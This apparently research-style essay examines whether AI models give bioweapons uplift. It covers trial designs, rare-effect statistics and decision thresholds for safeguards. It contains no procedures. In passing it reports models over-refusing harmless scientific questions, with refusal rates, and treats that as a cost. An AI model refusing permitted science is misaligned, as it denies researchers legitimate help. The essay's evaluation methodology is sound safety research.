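The closest counterpart in AI would be a trial of people who are already good at using it. Joe Torres, a co-author of the laboratory trial, says in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026) that Active Site is especially interested in possible uplift among "AI power users". The article also quotes other researchers who worry more about people with some scientific training than about complete novices, and reports that Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial later in the year. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by someone who worked on the first trial, calls for researchers to start piloting new designs for measuring uplift in experts.

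Researchers could recruit only power users, randomly assign half of them to work without AI, and compare the two arms' success rates without having to identify individual responders. The difficulty is deciding who counts as a power user. Researchers could test prompting skill before the trial, but calling people power users because they succeeded with AI would be circular. RAND's black cell was skilled with LLMs from the start, but it had no comparison team.

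Power users' advantage may also shrink. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models performed much worse on badly written prompts than 2026 models do. With the older models, a novice who knew how to write a good prompt may have had an advantage over one who didn't. If newer models give both of them good advice, more of any benefit should appear in the average, where a trial of ordinary novices can detect it.

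## Can a small study ever confirm or refute the claim?

People who point to power users and newer models may be right, but a sceptic will notice that their claim is hard to test. When trials found no clear rise in the average, they said that the top scores mattered more. If a trial finds no excess of top scores, they can say that the effect is too rare for a trial of that size to detect, that the participants didn't know how to use the model, or that the model was out of date. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers the laboratory result by arguing that help for experts matters more than help for novices and will come first. Rodriguez and colleagues point to the bad advice that mid-2025 models gave. Each reply is sensible on its own, but someone who can use all of them can keep the claim whatever the studies find, which would make it unfalsifiable.

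Sceptics can also explain away results that count against them. They can attribute a standout in the AI arm to luck, a lenient grader or a gifted participant. If a study finds a large average effect on computer-based tasks, as Zhang and colleagues did, sceptics can reply that answering questions is not laboratory work. So the charge applies to anyone who won't say in advance which result would change their mind.

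### When it is fair to move the claim

*Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) offers a way to separate fair revisions from excuses. On Mayo's account, data are evidence for a hypothesis only if they agree with it and it would probably have done worse in the test had it been false. Her earlier piece of the same title (Mayo, 2019) states the minimum requirement more plainly: a conjecture has not passed a severe test if people keep it after doing little or nothing that would have refuted it.

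She also argues that a hypothesis is risky only in relation to a test. The idea that AI turns a few people into very high performers is therefore not unscientific just because it is about rare cases. Its supporters may revise it after a null result, provided the new version makes a prediction that, if false, a feasible study would probably contradict. They can't count the data that prompted the revision as support for the new version. If the new version only explains why the last study found no effect, it merely rescues the idea from that result.

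Shifting the claim from the average participant to the tail easily passes this test. In 2024, Marcus was already worried about single successes, and if the claim is true, more people in the AI arm than in the control arm will exceed a high threshold set in advance.

Interest in expert users predates the laboratory result of 2026, so it was not a way to explain that result away. OpenAI had already recruited 50 biology PhDs for its 2024 trial. The appeal to better users predicts a larger gap between the arms when researchers select participants for their skill. If a trial of experts found no gap and supporters then said that these were the wrong experts, they would be protecting the claim from refutation, unless they had said beforehand who the right ones were.

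Rodriguez and colleagues' explanation is more specific, and so easier to refute, than "the next model will be better", which has no task or date attached. If bad advice was the main obstacle to cloning, AI users in a repeat of the study with 2026 models, which give more accurate advice, should have a success rate well above the original 16%. If the rate stays the same, the explanation is probably wrong.

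Saying that the effect is rarer than first claimed is the hardest reply to defend when a study finds nothing, because any study is likely to find nothing if the effect is rare enough. Someone who expected one responder in twenty and now says one in a thousand has made the claim harder to refute without giving a new reason to believe it.

### What a count of zero can rule out

Imagine that none of the 77 people in an AI arm reaches some very high standard. If each has a chance p of reaching it, the probability that nobody does is (1 − p)⁷⁷. This stays above 5% as long as p is below 3.8%, so a true rate of almost 4 in 100 is still compatible with a count of zero. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, there is a shortcut for a group of n people:

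upper 95% limit ≈ 3/n

The "rule of three" gives 3.9% for 77 people. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular disaster. They credited it to Hanley, who had described it with Lippman-Hand in 1983.

An outcome that happens to one person in a thousand will be absent from a group of 77 about 93% of the time. Researchers would need to watch 3,000 people and see no successes to bring the upper limit on the rate down to one in a thousand.

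Treating the upper limit as an estimate would be a mistake. If 1,000 people tried something dangerous, a rate of 3.9% would mean 39 successes, and a trial with no successes is a poor basis for predicting that many. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later predictions or decisions. It recommends that analysts state what they already believe as a probability distribution (a prior) and update it with the data.

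This is more honest, but it doesn't end the argument. Someone who expects a rate of one in a thousand, as firmly as if they had already watched 1,000 people, should expect about one in 1,077 after seeing no successes in 77 more. Someone who began by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely should expect one in 79 after the same result. Their estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, because nearly all of their disagreement comes from what they believed before the trial.

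Comparing success rates between two arms takes far more people than putting a limit on the rate in one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 success per thousand to 3 per thousand with the usual two-sided test, researchers would need nearly 8,000 people in each arm. They would expect about 8 successes without AI and 24 with it. According to METR, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, which is about $12,400 per participant. At that price, two arms of 8,000 would cost almost $200 million, though a study that large would presumably cost less per participant.

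### If AI helped two people in a hundred

A less extreme case is more useful for judging the existing trials. Suppose that scores without AI follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, on a scale whose maximum is far above the mean. AI adds 5 points for a random 2% of the people who use it and does nothing for the rest. An average person in that 2% would score 10 with AI, a score that fewer than one person in a hundred would reach without it.

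If 2% of participants respond to the AI and each gains 5 points, the mean rises by 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 points. The variance rises from 4 to 4 + (0.02 × 0.98 × 25) = 4.49, so the standard deviation rises 6%, from 2 to about 2.12. Neither change would be visible with 77 people per arm, because chance alone typically produces a gap of about 0.33 points between the means and a difference of about 11% between the standard deviations. In 21% of such trials, the AI arm would contain no responders (0.98⁷⁷ = 0.21).

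Looking directly at the top scores helps only a little. Suppose a standout is anyone who scores above 10. Without AI, 0.6% of people are standouts, and with it 1.6% are, so researchers should expect about 0.5 standouts in a control arm of 77 and 1.2 in the AI arm. The AI arm would have at least one standout 71% of the time if the responders exist, and 38% of the time if AI does nothing.

By Mayo's standard, a single standout is not good evidence for hidden responders, because one would appear in more than a third of trials even if the AI were useless. The absence of standouts is not good evidence against hidden responders either, because 29% of trials would have none even if AI greatly helped one person in fifty. Samples this small leave the claims that AI does and does not affect the tail about equally untested.

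Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, to whom Mayo's 2025 article is largely a reply, do not accept her standard. They measure evidence by a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. On that measure, seeing at least one standout favours the hypothesis that some people are responders over the hypothesis that the AI is useless by 0.71/0.38, or a little under two to one. Seeing none favours the useless-AI hypothesis by about the same amount. So in this case the evidence is slight by either standard.

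Mayo objects that Bayes factors ignore a method's error rates, so the evidence counts the same whether someone thought of a hypothesis before or after seeing the data. She also objects that the two hypotheses being compared may not cover all the possibilities. In an example she takes from her opponents, one white swan is overwhelming evidence for "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", although it hardly tests the 90% figure. Similarly, a score of 14 would be far more probable if AI had created responders than if everyone's score came from the bell curve above. But a few people in any group may be exceptionally good even without AI, in which case the bell curve was the wrong description of unaided performance.

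### What the laboratory trial could detect

Hong and colleagues planned their trial around a much larger effect. Based on pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 40.4% with both the internet and LLMs. About 75 people per arm would then give a 90% chance of a significant result. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expected completion rates of 12% and 27%, which would lower that chance to roughly three in four.

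Only about 6% of participants finished, which left little to compare between the arms. More people than expected succeeded at cell culture, but fewer than one in five in either arm succeeded at cloning, where the planners had assumed 58.5% would succeed without AI and 85.5% with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the control arm's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an AI that doubled the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them. From their planning figures, I estimate that they had expected AI to nearly triple the odds. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would have needed a little over 300 people per arm, four times as many as took part.

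Power describes what a trial was likely to find before anyone ran it, but Mayo prefers a version that uses the actual result. A non-significant result is good evidence that an effect is smaller than a given size only if an effect of that size would probably have produced a bigger difference than the one observed. In the laboratory, four people finished with AI and five without. The table shows how often the AI arm would have beaten that result by at least matching the control arm, if 6.6% of people could finish without AI.

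| True effect of AI on finishing the core tasks | Chance that the AI arm at least matches the control arm |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| 2 more people in 1,000 finish | 59% |
| 2 more people in 100 finish | 73% |
| The odds of finishing double | 92% |
| The odds of finishing triple | 99% |

The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, but it is still fairly good evidence against one because the AI arm did slightly worse. It is weak evidence against AI helping two more people in a hundred to finish, and almost no evidence either way on whether AI helps two more in a thousand. Even the 92% figure for a doubling would have been about 80% if two more AI users had finished.

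The forecasts did much worse. If 27% of AI users could complete the core tasks, about 21 of the 77 should have done so, and a count as low as four would be extraordinarily unlikely. So a small study can refute a claim if the claim is bold enough. The forecasters had given definite numbers. After they learned the results and saw one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk fell within a notably narrower range. They also said that if a future repeat found that AI multiplied success by five, they would associate that with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

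### Five people in each arm

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much smaller trial, the pilot at Los Alamos. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein, which takes about three days. Five controls had only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1. On the first attempt, three AI users and one control completed all three days. After a second attempt, the counts were four AI users and three controls. Mass spectrometry confirmed the protein for three AI users and two controls.

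If AI made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least this favourable to AI about 26% of the time. With five people per arm, even a one-sided exact test can't reach significance unless the arms differ by at least four successes. If AI raised the success rate from 20% to 60%, the pilot would have had only about a 14% chance of producing a significant result. The pilot's report correctly says that the results are consistent with uplift, but they are also consistent with no uplift and with AI moderately lowering the success rate.

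The report goes further and argues that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for uplift studies at all, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. It recommends "description over power", which means watching closely how people work with the AI and recording each mistake. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none, a mistake that an average would never have revealed.

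Close observation of this kind is probably the best way to learn how AI might help someone, but it can't show how often AI helps or whether a control participant would have found the same help on a website. The observers in the pilot also advised participants who got stuck, which makes the outcomes harder to interpret.

The report's suggested rule of thumb is to recruit a number of AI users equal to about one divided by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. For a very determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means at least 100 AI users. The aim is to detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 would include no such success 37% of the time, and by the rule of three it takes about 300 people to be 95% sure of seeing one. One person making a hundred attempts also differs from a hundred people making one each, because the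 persistent attacker learns from failure but has the same talents each time.

### Designs that would put the claim at risk

The number of participants a study needs depends heavily on its design. The figures below are for the invented example in which AI adds 5 points for 2% of its users.

| Design | People needed |
|---|---|
| Compare average scores | About 6,700 per arm |
| Count scores above 10, a cut-off fixed in advance | About 1,800 per arm |
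| Compare averages among skilled users, if 20% of them are responders | About 95 per arm |
| Give each person four tasks with AI and four without | About 150 in total |

The first three rows are for an 80% chance of a significant result. The last row is for a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one responder.

The best cut-off to register in advance depends on an effect nobody has yet seen. Researchers could avoid choosing a cut-off by comparing a quantile, such as the score that the top 5% of each arm exceed. In the example, AI raises that score by about 0.3 points, but with 77 people per arm, chance alone would typically shift it by about 0.7. Only about four people in each arm score above that point, so one unusual participant can move it, and the top 1% of an arm would be less than one person.

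The Los Alamos report recommends tasks that very few people in the control arm can finish. Such tasks suit a search for rare successes, because each success with AI is then stronger evidence that AI helped. But researchers learn almost nothing if the task is so hard that nobody in either arm finishes, which nearly happened in the laboratory trial.

Recruiting skilled users gives the largest saving in the table apart from repeated tasks, but it works only if responders are concentrated among the people selected, which is a guess. Novices do seem to have room to use the models better. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices with LLMs scored 28% on a test of virology troubleshooting, while the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. A user who only passed on the model's answers would therefore beat most novices, which suggests that part of the missing skill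 is knowing when to trust the model. That skill may be too common to produce rare standouts. A positive result would also not show how many skilled users there are outside the trial.

Testing each person on several tasks with AI and several without can show whether that person does better with AI, which a single comparison can't. If half the variance in scores is noise, four tasks in each condition would give an estimate of one person's gain with a standard error of about 1 point. Even with a strict correction for testing 150 people, researchers would have about a 94% chance of identifying any given person who gained 5 points. They would usually miss someone who gained 2 points.

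Zhang and colleagues came closest to this design, but they studied only ten people, from fields such as English, philosophy and political science. If one person in fifty is a responder, a group of ten has an 82% chance of containing none. No published trial discussed here combines many people with many tasks per person.

The method has practical limits besides the problem that people remember what they learned from the model. The tasks have to be short, so they test answers and plans better than they test weeks of laboratory work. The model may also be good at one task and bad at another, in which case a large gain may depend more on the task than on the person.

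Researchers could save effort by retesting only the standouts. They would invite back the top tenth of each arm and give each person several new tasks, randomly choosing which to do with AI. The standouts' scores should fall back towards the average equally on both kinds of task, so a remaining gap between scores with and without AI would be evidence that AI helps them. In the example, about 87% of responders would be in the top tenth of the AI arm. The design would miss people whom AI lifts from terrible to average, though they matter less for this dispute. A more serious weakness is that retesting can't find a responder if the first trial's sample didn't include one.

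### Steps, pooled trials and fitted curves

Researchers can also try to get more information from the participants they already have, for example by measuring how far each person progresses. Active Site points out that success rates on individual tasks and sub-steps are closer to 50%, where differences are easier to detect. At a 50% success rate, detecting a doubling of the odds of success with the trial's one-sided test takes about 105 people per arm, a third of the number needed at 6.6%.

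But progress through the early steps shows how typical participants do and may not predict success. In the cloning task, the AI arm was ahead at every step except the last, where it fell behind. Hong and colleagues plausibly suggest that people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually, but their trial ended too early to test this.

Multiplying the average success rates for each step can also underestimate how many people complete them all. Active Site describes the chance of completing all three core tasks as the product of the chances for each, which would hold if success on one task were unrelated to success on another. In the control arm, 18% succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production, which people could attempt only after getting their cells to grow. Multiplying those two rates gives about 2%, but 6.6% completed all three tasks. The same people evidently tended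 to succeed at both cloning and virus production, and they did so without AI. A reader who sees such a person in the AI arm may wrongly credit the model.

The Los Alamos report proposes splitting a procedure into independent segments so that, unlike in the larger trial, someone who fails the first can still attempt the second. This would show where AI helps, but it would show whether one person could complete the whole sequence only if researchers also tracked who passed every segment.

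Pooling trials would also increase the sample size. Ten AI arms of 77 people with no very high performers would lower the upper limit from 3.9% to about 0.4%. But the existing trials differ in their tasks, users, models and marking schemes, and a score of 8 for a written plan has no clear equivalent in laboratory work. Researchers would need to agree on a shared task and cut-off before starting. They would also have to include every trial, because standouts attract attention and a collection of trials chosen for having one would be worthless as evidence.

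Instead of recruiting thousands of people, researchers could fit a curve to each arm's scores and estimate the chance of scores higher than any they saw, but the result would depend mostly on which curve they chose. Under a bell curve, about one person in 3.5 million scores more than five standard deviations above the mean. Under a common alternative with heavier tails (a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation), about one in 1,500 does. With only 77 scores, both curves will often fit acceptably, so choosing one means assuming the answer to the question about rare performers that the trial was supposed to investigate.

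### Results go out of date

Even a well-designed trial tests particular models used by particular people. METR counted four frontier model launches during the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk, partly because users will become more familiar with LLMs and developers will build better tools around them. The Los Alamos pilot used a model that was already old when the pilot's report appeared.

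METR proposes running large trials about every six months, or even continuously, with new participants joining as new models come out. It also recommends registering predictions beforehand. This would make it much harder to use "a newer model" as an excuse, because anyone who did so would soon have to predict the next round's results. METR accepts that results would often arrive after a model's release, and limits the proposal to cases where a company can still tighten its safeguards.

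Regular trials would track changes in the average reasonably well, but they would take too long to detect very rare effects. With 77 AI users every six months, it would take about fifty years to reach the nearly 8,000 needed to detect a rise from 1 to 3 per thousand, and the pooled result would describe a mixture of models that nobody still used. An internet without AI will also probably become a less realistic comparison each year. Hong and colleagues already had to block AI summaries in search engines to keep their control arm free of LLMs.

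The Los Alamos report accepts that nobody can run a laboratory trial for every model release. It suggests running one or a few large experiments to find exactly where AI helps people, then turning those points into a benchmark for testing each new model. Such a benchmark could quickly show whether a model still recommends the wrong components for cloning. But it would test the model without its users, so it could not show whether a few unusual people get far more out of the model than everyone else.

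## What does it cost to dismiss a rare effect that is real?

Developers have to decide how to release each new model, even though no trial or benchmark has settled whether AI helps a few people a great deal. In its 2024 report, OpenAI argued that ordinary statistics are badly suited to this kind of decision because many methods aim to prevent false positives, whereas in judging a model's risks "false negatives are potentially much more costly than false positives".

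OpenAI wanted its trial to work as a "tripwire", a result that would signal a need for caution and further testing. A false alarm would then mean some extra work, while a miss could mean releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards. The extra work also carries some risk, because every repetition of the trial exposes more people to information about creating biological threats. OpenAI kept its trial to 100 people partly for this reason.

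Marcus worried that a single malicious expert might succeed, and wrote that in this field "even a tiny effect could literally be world-changing". He had in mind a pathogen as deadly as Covid-19, which killed millions. He also pointed out that a non-significant result cannot prove there is no effect.

The usual research conventions treat false positives as the worse error. A trial with a 5% risk of a false positive and 80% power has a 20% risk of missing the effect it was designed to find. Jacob Cohen, the psychologist who popularised the 80% figure, defended it by treating a false positive as about four times as serious as a false negative. That weighting makes sense for keeping chance findings out of psychology journals, but OpenAI's argument implies a weighting closer to the reverse. The laboratory trial of novices had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. If the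 researchers had accepted a 20% risk of a false positive instead of 5%, that chance would have been about two in three.

### The probability at which a precaution pays

Suppose a company is deciding whether to add a safeguard, and p is the probability that the effect is real. Let C be the cost of a needless precaution and L the cost of a missed danger. If the company acts, it makes a mistake only if the effect is not real, so the expected cost of error is (1 − p)C. If it does nothing, the expected cost is pL. Acting is the better choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which gives:

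act when p > C / (C + L)

| Cost of a missed danger, compared with a needless precaution | Act above this probability |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 10 times as high | 9.1% |
| 100 times as high | 1.0% |
| 1,000 times as high | 0.1% |

When L is 100 times C, the probability threshold for taking the precaution is 1/101, or about 1%. Someone who is 95% sure that the effect does not exist still gives it a 5% chance, so they should take the precaution.

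L is easy to overstate, because it is not simply the harm an attack would do. A real effect may never lead to an attack, and a safeguard may fail to stop one. Suppose an attack would cost 20,000 times as much as the safeguard, a real effect has a 1% chance of leading to one, and the safeguard would prevent half of such attacks. L is then about 100 times C. If the chance of an attack is 0.1% instead, the bar rises to about 10%. (A company also pays for a safeguard that turns out to be necessary, so L is strictly the harm prevented minus that cost.)

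There is little evidence on this chance, but some of it supports the sceptics. OpenAI found that dangerous biological information was already easy to find online, yet bioterrorism has been rare. It inferred that the main obstacle is more likely to be laboratory access or expertise than information. If so, a chatbot could make a few people excellent planners who would still fail in the laboratory.

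C also depends on which precaution the company takes. Luca Righetti, who worked on the laboratory trial, wrote for METR that companies must decide both when to start developing safeguards and when those safeguards must work reliably. Developing a safeguard costs money, but it doesn't restrict anyone until the company switches it on. If the loss is 1,000 units from a missed danger, 10 from needlessly restricting users and 1 from building an unused safeguard, the company should start building when the probability of danger reaches 0.1% and impose restrictions at about 1%.

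Righetti argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. Recent safety classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that waited for a positive trial would have no safeguards ready, and might have to delay a release or rush out poor ones. He adds that using safeguards early gives developers time to adjust them so that their models refuse fewer harmless scientific questions.

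Like Hong and colleagues, he suggests that trials may understate what a model can do once users and tools improve. But he says that nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate real effects, and he still takes the laboratory result as a sign of lower current risk. A null result should therefore count as evidence, though not as proof of safety.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that flawed safety assessments may create a "false sense of security". They think assessors overestimate how much attackers are held back by a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people pick up by doing a task. Their case study is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, which shows that a determined individual can overcome practical obstacles. But he did it years before chatbots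 like ChatGPT existed, so he would also have stood out in either arm of a trial, with or without AI.

### How far should a weak result move anyone?

To use the rule, a company needs a value for p, and it should revise that value as evidence comes in. The odds form of Bayes' theorem gives the size of the revision:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the Bayes factor described above. In the invented example where AI greatly helps one person in fifty, it was just under 2 for seeing at least one standout. That example assumed perfect bell curves and a cut-off fixed in advance. In real studies, graders are inconsistent, some participants are unusually gifted, and readers often pick out the standout after seeing the results, so 1.5 is a more reasonable figure for a typical case.

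Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that AI has a large effect on a few people. The odds are 0.05/0.95, or 0.0526. If seeing the standout multiplies those odds by 1.5, they become 0.0789, which is a probability of 7.3%. Ignoring the standout because the result was not significant is therefore a small mistake, much smaller than jumping to 50%.

Anyone who raises their estimate after seeing a standout also has to lower it after a trial without one. In the invented example, 5% rises to about 9% if a standout appears and falls to about 2.4% if none does. Weighted by how often each happens, the two estimates average 5%. Five independent standouts, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise 5% to about 29%, but only for someone who also counts the trials without one.

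The same arithmetic shows how much the laboratory trial should reassure people. Fewer participants finished the core tasks with AI than without it, which would happen about 43% of the time if AI had no effect, but only about 8% if AI doubled the odds of finishing. The table gives each claim a prior probability of 5% and compares it with the claim that AI has no effect.

| Claim about AI and the core tasks | Before the trial | After it |
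|---|---|---|
| It doubles the odds of finishing | 5% | 1.0% |
| It helps 2 more people in 100 to finish | 5% | 3.2% |
| It helps 2 more people in 1,000 to finish | 5% | 4.8% |

The result lowers the probability of the claim of a doubling to about the level at which a precaution stops being worthwhile if L is 100 times C. It barely changes the probability of the claim about two people in a thousand. So people who worry about rare effects can take the trial seriously and still reach the same decision as before.

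### A vaccine harm that the trials were too small to show

Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades, because trials with a few thousand patients usually miss harms that affect one person in ten thousand. So they collect reports from doctors and patients after a drug goes on sale. One report is weak evidence, since the patient might have fallen ill anyway, but researchers can use a cluster of reports to decide what to look for in larger datasets.

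A well-documented case is RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In the trials before licensing, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 in the control groups developed intussusception, a dangerous blockage of the bowel. The difference was not statistically significant. The vaccinated group was more than twice as large, so even if the vaccine did not raise the risk, five or more of the six cases would have occurred in that group about 39% of the time.

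The United States licensed the vaccine in August 1998. By early July 1999, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that, with about 1.5 million doses given, 14 to 16 cases would have occurred by chance in the week after a dose, so the reports did not exceed the number expected. But doctors report only some of the cases they see, and early figures from Minnesota and northern California, though inconclusive, also suggested a higher risk. The CDC recommended suspending the vaccine in July, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October.

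In 2001, Trudy Murphy and colleagues confirmed the danger. They compared 429 infants with intussusception to 1,763 without it, and found that the odds of intussusception were about 22 times as high 3 to 14 days after a first dose (95% interval 9.6 to 48.9). They estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. At that rate, the original trials would have had only one or two extra cases.

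The CDC was right to act on weak evidence, at least for American children, who rarely died of rotavirus. But around that time the virus killed more than 400,000 young children a year worldwide, mostly in poor countries, and the next widely used vaccines arrived only in the mid-2000s. For children in those countries, the precaution probably did much more harm than the vaccine would have. The same p can justify opposite decisions where C and L differ.

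The comparison with AI is imperfect because intussusception happens often enough for researchers to count cases. They could suspend the vaccine, gather several hundred cases and find out whether they had been right. With AI, the first clear evidence might be a successful biological attack, which would be too late for a warning.

Developers' records of misuse are probably the closest substitute. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people abused Claude, and tries to assess how much AI increased the harm they did. Such records could reveal attempts that no trial would include. But like any case report, they lack a control, because nobody observes the same attacker working without Claude.

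### Acting on a possibility is not believing it

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues are among the best-known sceptics. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), they reviewed the studies then available and concluded that popular concerns about AI and biological risk "are not supported by the available scientific evidence". Their closing section opens with Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

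They also say that it would be "irresponsible" to dismiss the possibility that AI could increase the risk, and they call for proportionate measures, so they disagree with OpenAI and Marcus less than it seems. They infer from the absence of a statistically significant difference that LLMs do not meaningfully increase the risk, but this inference is weak because the main comparisons involved only 45 and 100 people. Their stronger argument is that gathering information is only an early stage in an attack, and that no study had connected better access to information with success at later stages.

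That review covers models from 2024 and earlier. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, concludes that uplift now exists but mainly affects digital tasks, and that physical execution is still a substantial barrier. It too recommends safeguards proportionate to a model's capabilities, so that people can keep using AI for beneficial research.

A sceptic can agree that the potential harm justifies acting on a small chance that the effect is real, and still object to how people describe that decision. The size of the harm affects when to act, but it is not evidence that AI helps anyone. A company that adds a safeguard because of a 2% chance that the effect is real should go on saying that the effect probably does not exist. Otherwise, readers may later cite the safeguard as evidence of the effect, even though the company thought there was a 98% chance that it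 was absent.

This objection is correct, and it also applies to claims of safety. A company that releases a model after an inconclusive trial has not shown that the model is safe.

### Would the same reasoning justify any fear?

If missing a danger would do a million times as much harm as taking a precaution, the rule justifies the precaution at a probability of one in a million. No trial in this field could distinguish that probability from one in a billion. Anyone who can imagine a terrible enough outcome could then demand a precaution, and no evidence could show that it was unnecessary.

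Part of the answer is to count unlikely disasters on both sides. A safeguard that slows biologists might also delay a vaccine in the next pandemic. Any single safeguard is unlikely to do this, but the attack is also unlikely, and neither side can estimate such small probabilities well enough for the formula to help much.

Another part is to limit which fears qualify. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI treats a capability as relevant only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Requiring that a danger be measurable excludes fears that no evidence could weaken. Plausibility is harder to define, and people who disagree about a risk will often disagree about whether it is plausible.

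The fear of hidden standouts meets these tests better than an arbitrary fear would. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, so it is plausible that a skilled user could get valuable help from such a model. The claim also predicts a measurable excess of very high scores in the AI arm. These are reasons to give it more than a token probability, but they don't show whether that probability should be 5% or 0.5%.

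### What false alarms cost

Some of the harm falls on legitimate biology. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, along with the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, but refuses fewer requests. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, compared with 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

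Astra and the biology version had the same training, so Astra's tighter limits account for refusals on about one question in five. With refusals counted as wrong answers, the biology version scored 78.3% and Astra 63.3%. The test probably overstates how often ordinary biologists encounter refusals, because its questions are about dangerous subjects.

OpenAI offers the less restricted model only to organisations it approves. They have to show a legitimate life-sciences mission, a credible use and control over who has access. This eases the restrictions for a drug company, but does little for a student or an independent researcher.

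Safeguards also use computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI introduced the monitoring over concerns about hacking, not biology, but the figure gives some idea of how much computing power close monitoring can use.

The loss of credibility from false alarms is harder to estimate. If a company follows the rule with a bar of 1%, about 99 in 100 of the precautions it takes right at the bar will prove needless. Ten such independent alarms have a 90% chance of all being false. People who see only the outcomes may reasonably conclude that the company is always wrong and ignore the next warning, which makes C larger than the cost of the safeguard alone. Publishing the estimated probability with each precaution would help, because readers could then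 check whether about one in a hundred of the 1% warnings came true. Removing a safeguard once new evidence brought the probability below the bar would also help.

Righetti's point about early development partly answers the objection about biology, but only if companies use the extra time to make their classifiers more precise.

### The starting estimate does most of the work

Suppose people accept that a precaution is worth taking if the chance that the effect is real is above about 1%. Someone who starts at 5% should take it before seeing any trial and, in the invented example, should still take it whether or not the trial has a standout. Someone who starts at 0.1% should decline it in every case. With a likelihood ratio of 1.5, a standout changes the decision only for someone who started between about 0.66% and 0.99%.

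This is a problem for people who use standouts to argue for safeguards. If they are right about the costs and their starting estimate is well above 1%, they don't need the standouts, but if their estimate is far below 1%, one standout is not enough. Their case has to rest mainly on what the models can do, how many people might misuse them and how much a safeguard would help.

Sceptics are right that the argument depends on the prior, but so does their own. Someone who demands a significant result before acting is assuming either that the effect is very unlikely or that missing it would not be much worse than a false alarm. Peppin and colleagues call the claims extraordinary, which means that their prior is low. A very low prior was easier to defend in 2024, before Zhang and colleagues found that novices were much more accurate with LLMs on computer-based tasks. It is still fairly easy to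 defend for laboratory work.

### How developers treat inconclusive evidence

Many developers have had no human trial to interpret. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and listed a trial only for Anthropic. OpenAI's trials of GPT-4 and GPT-4o were from 2024. A year later, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) still described Anthropic as the only company running uplift trials with experts, and noted that outsiders could not replicate them.

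Companies with results differ in where they put the burden of proof. Amazon's 2026 trial required a statistically significant improvement, so an inconclusive result counted as no material uplift. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took nearly the opposite approach, allowing the company to keep its ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds.

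Anthropic applied that rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It later called the model's stricter safeguards "a precautionary decision", made because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* lists a 1.82-fold uplift in raw protocol scores for this model.

Anthropic has a higher threshold for models that could help a well-resourced team create novel weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* records that it had become "less clear" whether Anthropic could rule this out for later models, but that Anthropic kept its existing classification. Similar doubts therefore led to stricter treatment at the lower threshold but not at the higher one. This may be defensible, since the safeguards already in place would prevent some of the harm, leaving less benefit from adding more. It could also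 mean that Anthropic now requires stronger evidence before it acts.

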